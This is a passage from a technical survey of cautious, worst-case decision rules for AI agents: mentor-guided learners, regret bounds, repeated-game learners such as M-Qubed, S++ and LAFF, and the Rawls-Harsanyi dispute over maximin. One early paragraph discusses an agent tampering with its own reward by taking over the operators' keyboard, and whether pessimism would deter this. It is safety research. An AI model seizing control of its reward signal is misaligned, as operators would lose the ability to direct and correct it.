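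The same argument applies to good events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves an unprecedented cure to the mentor, just as it does an unprecedented disaster. The agent can still do better than its mentor at things that have happened before. Suppose choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives ½, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. From an informal argument, Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to do modestly better than people wherever those people overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain.

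Cohen and Hutter also hope that pessimism would discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. In one model, the reward might be whatever number someone types at a certain keyboard, and in another, how satisfied the operators are. If the agent's set includes both models, it values taking over the keyboard no more highly than it would under the second model alone. They present this argument as motivation and ask for more rigour before anyone finds it reassuring.

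The performance result holds only in the limit, with no rate of convergence, and it compares agent and mentor from the history the agent has reached. An agent already in Hell would match a mentor placed in the same Hell, so any assurance that the agent avoids Hell has to come from the precedent result. The exact calculations are also infeasible for any large class of models. Like an infra-Bayesian agent, this agent takes a minimum over models, but it still needs the true model to be among them.

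### How fast the agent learns

Two other designs come with rates. Kosoy obtains them by assuming a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing a finite MDP and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor never takes an action that reduces what the agent can earn in the long run, and in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε.

The agent samples a hypothesis in proportion to the hypothesis's current probability and follows the best policy for it over a fixed number of steps. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor would have some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never does anything ruinous. If not, the agent lets the advisor choose and observes what happens. The agent permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls too low.

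On a scale where the best possible loss is 0 and the worst is 1, the agent's regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and it delegates about (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times. If the discount factor makes the agent look about a million steps ahead, this gives a regret bound of about 0.03 and about 32 delegations, ignoring constants. But one of the constants in the regret bound is N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. For ten hypotheses this is about 32, which raises the bound to about 1, the top of the scale.

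Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, on the grounds that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice. Their agent has to carry over advice from similar states. Each state is a point in n-dimensional space, and the key assumption is that using the mentor's action from a nearby state costs little:

| chance of avoiding catastrophe with the right action − chance with the action from state s′ | ≤ L × distance from s to s′

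For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably call for the same treatment. The agent predicts what the mentor would do and checks how far the current state is from the nearest one where it asked and got that answer. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks again. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions.

Over T steps, with constants and logarithms left out, the calculation goes as follows:

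1. The agent asks about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times at random, which leaves about T^(1/(2n+2)) wrong predictions.
2. It acts on a wrong prediction only in a familiar state. With a threshold of T^(−1/(n+1)), each one adds at most about that much to the probability of catastrophe.
3. The total added probability is therefore about T^(−1/(2n+2)). A catastrophe can cost at most T steps of reward, so the regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

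Dividing by T gives the average regret per step:

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Average regret after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.10 | 10⁹ |
| 5 | 11/12 | 0.32 | 10¹⁸ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | 10³³ |

The number of questions grows at the same rate. In ten dimensions, the agent would still be asking at more than half of its first million steps. The number of questions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Irreversibility probably doesn't explain the growth rate, because a 2012 bound by Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko has the same exponent for infinite-state problems in which the agent can recover from every error. Plaut and colleagues suggest that records from before deployment could considerably reduce the number of questions.

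Their regret does include the loss that matters in Heaven or Hell. The mentor and the agent start in the same state and then follow their own paths, so an agent in Hell has a regret of almost T if its mentor reached Heaven. The result also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed rule from a known and fairly simple class, and that the agent can measure distances between states perfectly. The second assumption amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

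| Agent | World | Mentor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | Any model in a countable class | Any policy in a countable class | At least the mentor's value in the limit, with no rate |
| Kosoy | One of N finite MDPs | Never ruinous, sometimes optimal | Near the optimum, with regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) |
| Plaut and colleagues | MDP with infinitely many states | Fixed rule whose advice carries over to similar states | Near the mentor's reward, with average regret of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) |

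### Mediocre mentors and missed dangers

A mentor can pass lock-in on to the agent. Suppose the mentor on the joint project has never left the routine. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns to keep to the routine and has no regret, although it forgoes 0.4 a period. Cohen and Hutter's agent may ask a few times, but it has no reason to continue once it learns that the mentor never joins. Kosoy's guarantee doesn't apply, because this mentor never takes the best action.

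A little variety changes this. A mentor who joins at random in one period out of twenty earns 0.42 on average. Cohen and Hutter's result then guarantees at least 0.42 in the long run. Kosoy's applies with any ε below 0.05 and guarantees an average close to 0.8 if the agent looks far enough ahead. Her advisor can perform poorly as long as it is safe. If no action is ruinous, even an advisor that acts at random is enough, although an agent that always delegated to it would earn only what random choices earn.

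Mentors who overlook a danger are a more serious problem. Suppose a delivery robot's mentor takes a short cut across a frozen river one day in a thousand and has not yet fallen through. Kosoy's agent assumes that its advisor never does anything ruinous, so it counts the ice as safe and may cross every day. Once the mentor has crossed, crossing is no longer unprecedented, so Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer rules out further crossings by their agent. A quantilizer with the mentor as its base distribution would at least limit how many times more often than the mentor the robot crossed. Plaut and colleagues measure regret only against the mentor, so if the mentor eventually falls in, an agent that does the same has no regret.

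These agents learn from what the mentor does, whereas in many other designs the mentor watches the agent and steps in when something looks dangerous. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervising mentor might fail to recognise that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble into it. For example, a courier who always takes the road is safe from thin ice without knowing that the ice is thin, but might see nothing wrong with a robot's new route across the river when asked to approve it.

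## Caution between agents

In the joint project, the chance of success was fixed regardless of the agent's caution. But if a project needs a willing partner, and that partner also plans for the worst case, each agent's caution gives the other a good reason to be cautious.

### Security levels

An agent's security level in a game is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do:

security level = max over π of ( min over the others' actions of the agent's expected payoff )

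This is the best worst-case value again, with the other players in the role of Nature. In a stag hunt, two hunters choose separately what to hunt. A hunter receives

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

A hunter who goes for stag with probability x gets 3 − 3x on average if the partner hunts hare. This worst-case payoff is highest at x = 0, so the security level is 3, and two maximin hunters get 3 each when they could have had 4 each by both hunting stag.

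In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating with probability x guarantees an expected payoff of 1 − x, so the security level is 1, which a player secures by always defecting. Two maximin players therefore defect and get 1 each, when they would have gotten 2 each by cooperating.

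Worst-case reasoning causes the loss in the stag hunt but not the loss in the prisoner's dilemma. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, joining earns more on average when 4q > 3, or q > 0.75. A Bayesian who puts q at 0.8 therefore joins, while a maximin hunter who puts it between 0.7 and 0.9 does not, because they plan for 0.7. In a single round of the dilemma, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so a Bayesian defects too.

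The delivery robot took the bridge to minimise its largest regret, but the same rule doesn't help the hunters. The largest regret is 3 for stag and 1 for hare, so a hunter following this rule chooses hare. Randomly hunting stag a quarter of the time reduces the largest regret to 0.75, but two hunters who do this average 2.5 each, less than if both had hunted hare.

In some games, caution is good for the pair. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) uses a version of Chicken in which each player yields or dares. Each gets 0.5 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.25.

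| Game | Security level | Two maximin players get | Best equal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chicken | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625, by taking turns to dare |

Two cautious players of Chicken get twice what either could guarantee alone, because each one's yielding benefits the other.

The hare hunters are stuck because each expects the other to hunt hare. Unlike the robust planner's untested estimate, this expectation is correct and is confirmed every day. To escape, both have to hunt stag on the same day. If each independently tries stag on one day in 20, they will both do so about once in 400 days, by which time each has lost about 56 points. One hunter would lose less by hunting stag every day in plain view of the other. If the partner needs five days to be convinced, the hunter loses 15 points, which 15 days of joint hunting make up.

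People also give up possible gains for safety when they can't judge what a partner will do. In *An experimental study on the effect of ambiguity in a coordination game*, Kelsey and Roux (2015) offered players an ambiguity-safe option that belongs to no Nash equilibrium and that players would eliminate by repeatedly ruling out dominated strategies. Players still chose it quite often, which ambiguity aversion would explain.

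People sometimes have a prediction even about an unfamiliar partner, though. In *Ambiguity when playing coordination games across cultures*, Laban-Peryman and Kelsey had British and East Asian students at the University of Exeter play a stag hunt and a bargaining game. Some played with a partner from their own culture and others with a partner from the other one, which they could tell from the partner's appearance. The researchers expected safer choices with an unfamiliar partner, but the players appeared to use cultural stereotypes as predictions. If so, they had a prior about the unfamiliar partner, possibly a bad one, and the experiment is only a weak test of Knightian uncertainty.

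### A floor that allows cooperation

When the same players meet again and again, an agent can make its cooperation depend on what the partner does. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move. It seems too trusting for a maximin agent, since the first move risks a payoff of 0. But its losses can't add up. Compared with a guarantee of 1 a round,

- a round in which only the partner defects costs tit-for-tat 1 point;
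- a round in which only tit-for-tat defects gains it 2 points;
- a round of mutual cooperation gains it 1 point, and a round of mutual defection changes nothing.

After the partner defects, tit-for-tat goes on defecting until the partner cooperates. The partner therefore has to give it a round worth 3 before it can take advantage again, and over T rounds

total payoff ≥ T − 1

Over T rounds, an agent playing tit-for-tat scores exactly T − 1 points against a partner who always defects and 2T against another tit-for-tat player. Over 100 rounds, those totals are 99 and 200. Always defecting would score 100 and 102 against the same partners, so by playing tit-for-tat the agent risks 1 point for a possible gain of 98.

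A strict maximin agent still refuses to play tit-for-tat, because its worst-case total is T − 1, compared with T for constant defection. If the agent compares long-run averages instead, the two strategies tie with a floor of 1. The best-effort tie-breaker does not favour tit-for-tat, because constant defection earns more against a partner who cooperates unconditionally and has a higher best case, at 3 a round rather than 2.

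The argument depends on the payoffs, and it fails in the stag hunt. Suppose an agent starts with stag and then copies its partner's previous move, while the partner alternates between hare and stag. The agent hunts stag alone every other day, so it averages 1.5, half its security level. In the dilemma, such a partner would have to let the agent exploit it before each new exploitation, but in the stag hunt a hare hunter gains nothing extra when its partner hunts stag.

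An agent can protect itself in the stag hunt by setting a fixed limit on its losses, as the infra-Bayesian agent did when it joined the project on probation. It might hunt stag until it has lost 12 points and then hunt hare permanently. It would reach that limit after four failed hunts, and 12 days of joint hunting would make up a loss of that size.

### A partner who never forgives

A grim-trigger player cooperates until its partner defects once, then always defects. An agent that defects against it to explore earns 3 in that round, but at most 1 in every later round. Over T rounds, the agent scores at least T − 2 points less than it would with steady cooperation. The loss is irreversible, but the agent's security level does not reflect it, because the agent still gets its guaranteed 1 a round.

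Never defecting can lose an agent just as much. Powers and Shoham point out in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* that no learner can do its best against both a grim-trigger player and a partner who always cooperates, because it has to defect to tell them apart. An agent that never defects gives up 1 point a round if its partner would have tolerated defection. The problem has the same structure as Heaven or Hell, since a wrong guess either way loses about T points.

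One way to handle grim-trigger partners, which respond to a single defection by defecting forever, is to assume that they do not occur. If a partner remembers only the last k rounds and reacts only to the agent's moves, its punishment ends k rounds after the defection. Another approach, from Powers and Shoham, is to compare the learner with the best average payoff still available after some initial sequence of moves. This standard is lenient because a learner that has already set off the grim trigger can meet it by defecting forever.

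Ordinary measures of regret have a more basic fault in repeated games. A no-regret learner does at least as well as any fixed action would have done against the moves its partner actually made. Against tit-for-tat, a different action would have changed those moves, but the measure holds them fixed. Defecting therefore always seems 1 point better, so the learner defects and ends up with 1 point a round instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

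*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a measure called repeated policy regret. It compares the agent's total payoff with the best total in hindsight when all players can respond to the history of play. In experiments on games like the stag hunt, learners that minimised repeated policy regret reached more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs. However, the measure is hard to minimise because it is non-convex, and the proposed algorithms need an optimisation oracle, a simplified version of the measure, or opponents who change slowly. A better measure also can't make every partner learnable, because in some repeated games no strategy always matches the best reply to an adaptive partner, according to *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022).

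### Infra-Bayesian haggling

Infra-Bayesian haggling, an idea that originates with Kosoy, is a possible route to cooperation for agents that don't know each other's payoffs. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the others respond to its moves, with a prior weight on each. A hypothesis is a small machine that changes state as the players move, with a list of the replies that are possible in each state. Its value is the most the agent can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true. The agent proceeds as follows:

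1. It keeps the hypotheses that fit everything it has observed.
2. From those with the highest value, it draws one at random according to the prior.
3. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until another player makes a move that the hypothesis excludes. It then returns to the first step.

The agent therefore begins with ambitious hypotheses and lowers its demands as observations rule them out. Every list of hypotheses includes the hypothesis that anything can happen. No observation can falsify it, and its value is what the agent can secure without help, so the agent always has a fallback.

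In the prisoner's dilemma, the most ambitious hypothesis is that the partner will cooperate while the agent defects. It is worth 3, so both agents start by defecting, and both have to drop it at once. They then try hypotheses on which the partner tolerates defection most of the time, and these fail too. Where they stop depends on their priors:

| Agent 1's ambitious hypotheses, compared with agent 2's | Expected outcome | Average payoffs |
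|---|---|---|
| About as many | Both cooperate nearly all the time | About 2 each |
| Slightly fewer | Both usually cooperate, but agent 2 sometimes defects | Below 2 for agent 1, above 2 for agent 2 |
| Far fewer | Mutual defection or, less probably, agent 2 defects half the time | 1 each, or 1 and 2.5 |

Mutual defection is the more likely result in the last row because the fallback hypothesis is simple and can't fail. An agent that quickly lowers its demands can therefore end up with only its security level, and its partner may gain nothing from this.

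Even agents with compatible demands have to start cooperating at the same moment. Password hypotheses are meant to make this possible. They hold that anything can happen while the agent plays a certain sequence of moves, the password, but that afterward the partner cooperates for as long as the agent does. If two hunters finish their passwords on the same day, both hunt stag, see that the other did too, and never stop. If one finishes while the other is still hunting hare, the one that finished discards that password and tries another. With two possible moves, there are 2,046 passwords of one to ten moves, so the hunters have many chances to finish together.

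The method also requires every hypothesis to be resettable, meaning the agent can return to the starting state from any state. Otherwise, testing one hypothesis could ruin the agent's chances under another. A grim-trigger partner is not resettable. Haggling agents start the dilemma by defecting, so such a partner would defect in every later round and limit them to a payoff of 1 per round.

There is a proof for a single agent. If a hypothesis on its list is true, the agent's average payoff approaches at least that hypothesis's value as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The shortfall is at most

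3(1 − γ) × |H| × N² × R

where |H| is the number of hypotheses, N the largest number of states in any of them, and R the difference between the highest and lowest reward. For the 2,046 passwords in the stag hunt, N is 11 and R is 4, so a shortfall of 0.01 requires an agent that looks about 300 million rounds ahead. The bound may be very loose, but it grows with the number of passwords, and the agents need many passwords to find each other. A second result extends the guarantee to the infinite class of all such hypotheses by letting the agent's list grow as γ rises.

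It is only a conjecture that two haggling agents will cooperate, and it has two parts. The first covers games like the stag hunt, which have a single Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where no agent can do better without another doing worse. The agents should reach this outcome with probability 1 as the permitted number of states grows, provided that passwords keep some minimum share of the prior and vary enough in length. The reasoning is that the number of passwords grows exponentially with their length, while the number of ways the agents can be out of step grows much more slowly.

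The second part of the conjecture is that in any two-player game, the agents end up either near a Pareto-efficient outcome or with one agent at its minimax payoff (here the same as its security level) and the other playing its best reply. The latter case is broad enough to include mutual defection, so the conjecture could be true even if haggling often failed in the dilemma.

Both arguments are informal, and they cover only hypotheses that list possible replies without giving them probabilities. A partner who hunts stag but switches to hare at random on 1% of days would eventually falsify every hypothesis worth more than 3. The agent would then hunt hare forever, although hunting stag would have averaged 3.96.

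When three players haggle, they can settle on an outcome that is bad for everyone. Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if their requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. Otherwise nobody gets anything. All three first ask for 3. If they lower their requests at a similar pace, Alice and Bob settle at 2, although all three would be better off with (3, 3, 1).

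### Learners with a fallback

Programs that combine a floor with a search for cooperation are older than haggling. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, set three requirements, each with a small margin of error:

- Against a chosen class of partners, the learner earns as much as the best reply would.
- With a copy of itself, it earns at least as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
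- Against anyone, it earns at least its security level.

In the stag hunt, the second requirement means hunting stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is much weaker, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

Their first program, MetaStrategy, starts by playing the strategy that would give it the highest payoff if the partner made its best reply, and checks whether the partner adapts. If the partner doesn't, MetaStrategy looks for its own best reply. Whenever its average payoff falls too far below its security level, it plays maximin for a while and then checks again. However, MetaStrategy only allows for partners who ignore the history of play, and in the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to any such partner is to defect.

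A later program, Manipulator, allows for partners who remember the last k rounds. It offers an outcome that is better for both players than their security levels and punishes the partner for departing from it. With copies of itself, it earned more than any other algorithm in Powers and Shoham's tests. The time it needs for exploration grows with

(number of actions)^k / λ

where λ is the smallest probability that the partner gives to any action. This is about 100,000 for two actions, a memory of ten rounds and λ = 0.01.

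Manipulator has to know its partner's payoffs. Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, built a learner called M-Qubed that knows only its own. It first values every action as if it paid the maximum, so it tries risky ones early. It also records how far its total payoff has fallen below its security level, and the weight it gives to a cautious rule is

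(loss so far / tolerated loss)¹⁰

The weight is about 0.1% when the loss is half the limit and about 35% at nine tenths of it. Once the loss reaches the limit L, M-Qubed plays its maximin strategy for good. If v is its security level, its expected average after t rounds is therefore at least

v − (L + v)/t

Because the fallback is permanent, an unlucky start may lock M-Qubed into maximin when other strategies would yield higher payoffs. A higher limit makes this less likely but allows larger losses.

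When Crandall and Goodrich removed parts of M-Qubed, they found that its initial optimism mattered most for cooperation between copies. Removing the maximin strategy made no difference to that cooperation. But without it, M-Qubed lost for the whole game in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see its current strategy.

In a tournament of 17 learners, M-Qubed had the highest average payoff across 12 games. One of its strongest rivals was a satisficing learner, which has no guaranteed minimum payoff. This learner has an aspiration level, which is its estimate of an achievable payoff. It repeats an action that meets this level and otherwise tries another, and it adjusts the level towards the payoffs it receives.

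Two satisficing learners with aspirations between 1 and 2 can quickly reach cooperation in the dilemma. If only one defects, the other is dissatisfied and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch to cooperating, and from then on both are content with 2. If their aspirations fall below 1 before they reach cooperation, they are content with mutual defection instead.

A partner who always defects can push a satisficing learner below its security level. Suppose the learner starts by cooperating, and its aspiration starts at 2 and moves a tenth of the way towards each payoff. It cooperates six times before it settles on defection, so it loses 6 points, while tit-for-tat would lose 1. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) had already named security as a requirement for such learners, along with efficient outcomes when partners are willing to cooperate.

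The table compares M-Qubed with the satisficing learner in the 2011 tournaments. Payoffs run from 0 to 1. In constant-sum games, one player's gain is the other's loss. The population shares come from a version of the tournaments in which successful learners became more common over 1,000 generations.

| Result | M-Qubed | Satisficing learner |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff, stag hunt | 0.620 | 0.679 |
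| Average payoff, prisoner's dilemma | 0.301 | 0.294 |
| Average payoff, random constant-sum games | 0.532 | 0.472 |
| Final share of population, stag hunt | 33.4% | 66.3% |
| Final share of population, prisoner's dilemma | 1.4% | 98.6% |

The floor was most useful in the constant-sum games, where M-Qubed came first and the satisficing learner second to last. In the dilemma, the satisficing learner took over once the population had changed, probably because few exploiters were left to protect against. Even M-Qubed's winning score in the dilemma, 0.301, was only a quarter of the way from mutual defection (0.2) to mutual cooperation (0.6).

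A limit on losses also applies to each partner separately. In the random constant-sum games, M-Qubed lost a small, bounded amount to each of its stronger opponents. As those opponents became more common, its share of the population fell to zero.

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms on six measures, including worst-case performance, in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. A learner called S++ came first or second every time. It applies aspirations to whole strategies instead of single moves. It estimates the most that each strategy could earn and considers only those that could meet its current aspiration, which it updates from its recent payoffs. By average payoff, the others ranked as follows:

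| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Manipulator | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Generalised tit-for-tat | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| M-Qubed | 14 | 20 | 4 |

M-Qubed learns slowly, so it needs long games to do well. Tit-for-tat falls behind in long games because it doesn't adapt. Learners that minimise ordinary regret also did poorly.

S++ cooperated well with copies of itself, but when it played four games with people, the two sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with each other either. Crandall and colleagues then built S#, a version of S++ that can send and respond to simple messages about its plans. In a study with 66 participants and three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. The messages were not binding, so they did not change anyone's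 security level. They probably helped by making it easier to predict the partner's next move, which a player in a stag hunt needs to do before choosing stag.

### Refusing a bad bargain

S++ gives in to a partner that insists on an unfair deal, because giving in is the best reply. This protects its payoff in the short run but gives other designers a reason to build bullies. In Chicken, a bully that always dares gets a payoff of 1 per round against a partner that yields, and the partner gets 0.25.

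DiGiovanni and Tewari designed LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly) to remove this incentive. LAFF tries a fixed series of strategies with falling targets. The first target is what a successful bully would earn, the next is a fair share, and the last is LAFF's security level. It moves to the next strategy when its average payoff falls short of the target by more than a margin that shrinks over time. It also does not adapt to a partner that leaves it with less than a set standard of fairness.

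The fair share comes from the egalitarian bargaining solution, which makes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security levels as large as possible. To enforce it, LAFF may have to punish deviations. A punishment of K rounds is enough if

K × (partner's fair share − partner's security level) > partner's gain from deviating once

In the dilemma, this condition is K × (2 − 1) > 3 − 2, so two rounds of punishment are enough. In the stag hunt, no punishment is needed because a hunter who deserts a joint hunt loses 1 point.

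Standing firm can push LAFF below its security level. In Chicken, the fair solution is to take turns daring. Against a bully that always dares, LAFF gets 0.25 when it yields and 0 when it insists on its turn, for an average of 0.125. The bully averages 0.5, less than the 0.625 it would have earned by taking turns.

The theorem for LAFF reflects this conflict. Ignoring logarithmic factors, LAFF's regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3) against fixed strategies with limited memory, learners that adapt to LAFF, and arbitrary adversaries. Against adversaries, regret is measured relative to LAFF's security level. But the guarantee doesn't cover partners that would hold LAFF below its fairness standard, or adversaries that would earn about a fair share or more against its maximin strategy.

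DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 games of 200,000 rounds. Against a bully, LAFF averaged 0.55 per round and the bully 0.61. A standard Q-learner, which gave in, averaged 0.68 and its bully 0.85. LAFF therefore earned 0.13 less per round than the Q-learner, and its bully earned 0.24 less. Two copies of LAFF averaged 0.77 and 0.74, and neither could have gained by switching to another algorithm in the test. The same was true of a bully paired with a Q-learner, so designers might still choose bullies, although two bullies that met averaged only 0.48 and 0.44. In three of the games, LAFF's regret kept growing in proportion to time even against partners that were not exploiting it, possibly because the tests for changing strategy are hard to tune.

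A fixed standard of fairness can also prevent a reasonable agreement. Suppose a partner in Chicken proposes to dare in 60% of rounds and yield in the rest. LAFF would average 0.55, more than twice its security level, but its standard is 0.625, so it holds out for equal turns. If neither gives way, both dare in 10% of rounds. LAFF then averages 0.525 and its partner 0.6, and each gets less than it would under either proposal.

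## Telling justified caution from needless caution

An agent that holds out for a fair share, or keeps to a routine because a project might fail, gives up rewards by being cautious. Philosophers and economists argued about when caution is worth that loss long before anyone built such agents, and their best-known dispute is about maximin.

### A job in Chicago

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He argued that they would use maximin, and so choose the rules under which the worst-off person does best. The economist Harsanyi (1975) replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that nobody could live by maximin. Suppose someone in New York is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that starts tomorrow, so they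 would have to fly. Under maximin, they must turn down the Chicago job because the plane might crash, however unlikely that is and however much better the job is. Maximin would also stop people from crossing streets or driving over bridges.

Expected utility gives a limit instead. If the Chicago job is better than the local one by g, and dying is worse than the local job by L, the person should fly when

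chance of a crash < g / (g + L)

Even if L is 100,000 times g, flying is right whenever the chance is below about one in 100,000. Harsanyi objects that maximin has no such limit, so a choice can depend entirely on an event that the person considers almost impossible.

The example works against maximin over outcomes, but robust planners apply maximin to models and average over outcomes within each model. If every model in the planner's set puts the chance of a crash at one in ten million or less, the worst case reduces the advantage of the Chicago job by only 1%, and the planner flies. It stays at home only if the set contains a model in which crashes are fairly common. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* similarly distinguishes ambiguity aversion, as a ground for worst-case reasoning, from risk avoidance, which gives bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities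 are known. Robust planners and infra-Bayesian agents rely only on ambiguity aversion, so Harsanyi's objection applies to them only when their set of models is badly chosen.

Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic structure of society, not small decisions. Harsanyi found this reply inept. In another of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. Under maximin, the cancer patient gets the drug and gains a few months, while the other patient dies. A country faces the same choice when it divides a medical budget among hundreds of thousands of patients. Harsanyi is right that scale makes no difference here, but Rawls also argued, more convincingly, that maximin suits only special circumstances.

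### Conditions for using the rule

Rawls accepted that maximin is often a poor rule. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) lists the features of his thought experiment that were supposed to make maximin rational there. The people choose between two well-defined options and can't say how likely they are to end up in the worst position. That position is acceptable under one option and intolerable under the other, and nobody can revise the decision later.

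In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's criteria to defend a precautionary principle, mainly for environmental threats. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives his four conditions for using maximin:

- Probabilities for the outcomes are unavailable or very unreliable.
- The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum.
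- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable results.
- The feared outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The joint project is not a case of this kind, even though the robust planner has no probabilities for p and p = 0.3 is plausible. A reward of 0.3 per period is hardly unacceptable when the routine yields 0.4, and under the planner's reward function, 0.8 is worth twice as much as 0.4.

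None of the four designs checks all these conditions before it applies its rule. A robust planner assumes that probabilities are unavailable and relies on the designer to exclude unrealistic models from its set. An infra-Bayesian agent does somewhat better, because it can give a far-fetched hypothesis a small weight. In safe policy improvement, the operators already live with the baseline's results, so the guaranteed minimum is presumably acceptable, but the method doesn't check whether the alternatives could be intolerable. Quantilizers are meant for tasks where harm could be enormous and designers have little use for more than adequate performance, but their bound covers bizarre harms as well as realistic ones.

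The condition about gains above the minimum is the hardest for these designs to meet, because they add up rewards, so a gain of 0.1 above the minimum counts as much as a loss of 0.1 below it. A designer who didn't care about such gains could cap the reward at 0.4 a period. The project would then be worth at most 0.4p, and an agent that maximised its average reward would choose the routine without any worst-case reasoning. This supports Harsanyi's further claim that maximin leads to reasonable choices only where maximising expected utility leads to much the same choices. The claim is harder to apply when the agent has no prior, because it then can't calculate expected utility.

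Other critics doubt that a list of conditions can separate justified caution from needless caution. *There is no core to precaution* argues, in reply to Gardiner, that no single decision rule captures what careful people do, and that a handful of practices from navigation better match the intuitions he appeals to. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends earlier impossibility results against precautionary rules to cases where probabilities are missing or values have no common scale. A designer may therefore do better with several separate tests, even though their results can conflict.

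### Same floor, better elsewhere

A policy's caution is needless if another policy has the same worst-case value, does at least as well in every model and does better in some. This is the idea behind best-effort policies. The slower action in the two-state example from the section on robust MDPs is needlessly cautious by this definition.

For the joint project, the verdict depends on how the designer measures the floor. If the agent adds up discounted rewards, trying the project lowers the worst case slightly, so the test has nothing to say against the routine. The result changes if only the long-run average counts. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, study agents that can remember everything while Nature has to commit to one model for the whole run. They prove that a policy has the best possible floor if its average regret shrinks to zero under every model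 in the set. The floor is then

min over P in 𝒫 of (the best long-run average under P)

For the joint project, this is the lowest value of max(0.4, p), which is 0.4. The routine's lowest value is also 0.4. But a learner that tries the project and then keeps the better option averages 0.8 in the long run when p is 0.8, so by this measure, never leaving the routine is needless caution.

Such learners exist if the agent can always get from one part of the world to another, apart from states that it leaves for good under every policy. Wang and Si construct a problem without such a condition in which every policy's regret grows in proportion to time. Finite losses, however large, don't affect a long-run average, so a policy with the best possible floor can still do terribly for the first million periods. Wang and Si therefore also measure transient value, the agent's total reward over T periods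 minus T times the floor. In the worst case, an ordinary learner's transient value falls without limit, typically in proportion to √T, because the learner never stops exploring.

### Losses that last

A failed trial of the joint project costs 0.4 and leaves the next period as it was, so the fear of failure is a weak reason to stay away. Suppose instead that one failure closed both the project and the routine for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the routine is worth 40. One attempt at the project followed by a return to the routine is worth

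0.8 × (1 + 0.99 × 40) ≈ 32

even if the agent knows that p is 0.8. Joining every time is worth less than 4. Caution is clearly right here, and it doesn't depend on any uncertainty about p.

This test gives no answer if the cautious option could also do permanent damage. Steigleder and colleagues make this objection to the philosopher Henry Shue, who applied Rawls's reasoning to climate policy. Shue argues that ambitious emissions cuts have acceptable costs, while unambitious cuts risk an irreversible catastrophe. Steigleder and colleagues answer that nobody yet knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system would look like or how to build it in time, and that the ambitious measures may carry catastrophic risks too. Their argument means that somebody has to compare the two risks, though it doesn't show that they are equally large. A simple appeal to irreversibility was supposed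 to make that comparison unnecessary. In "Heaven or Hell", where both actions are permanent and look alike, the comparison is impossible without outside help.

### Does the worst model survive the data?

An agent with data can check whether its worst model is still credible. With the confidence bound used for the joint project, an average of 0.8 over six trials rules out p = 0.3, but ruling out every p below 0.4 takes ten trials at that average. The agent can therefore rule out its original worst model while slightly better ones still justify the routine.

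The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a measure called the detection-error probability. Suppose a statistician has to decide between the agent's best-guess model A and its worst-case model B by picking whichever makes the data more likely. The detection-error probability is the average chance of a mistake:

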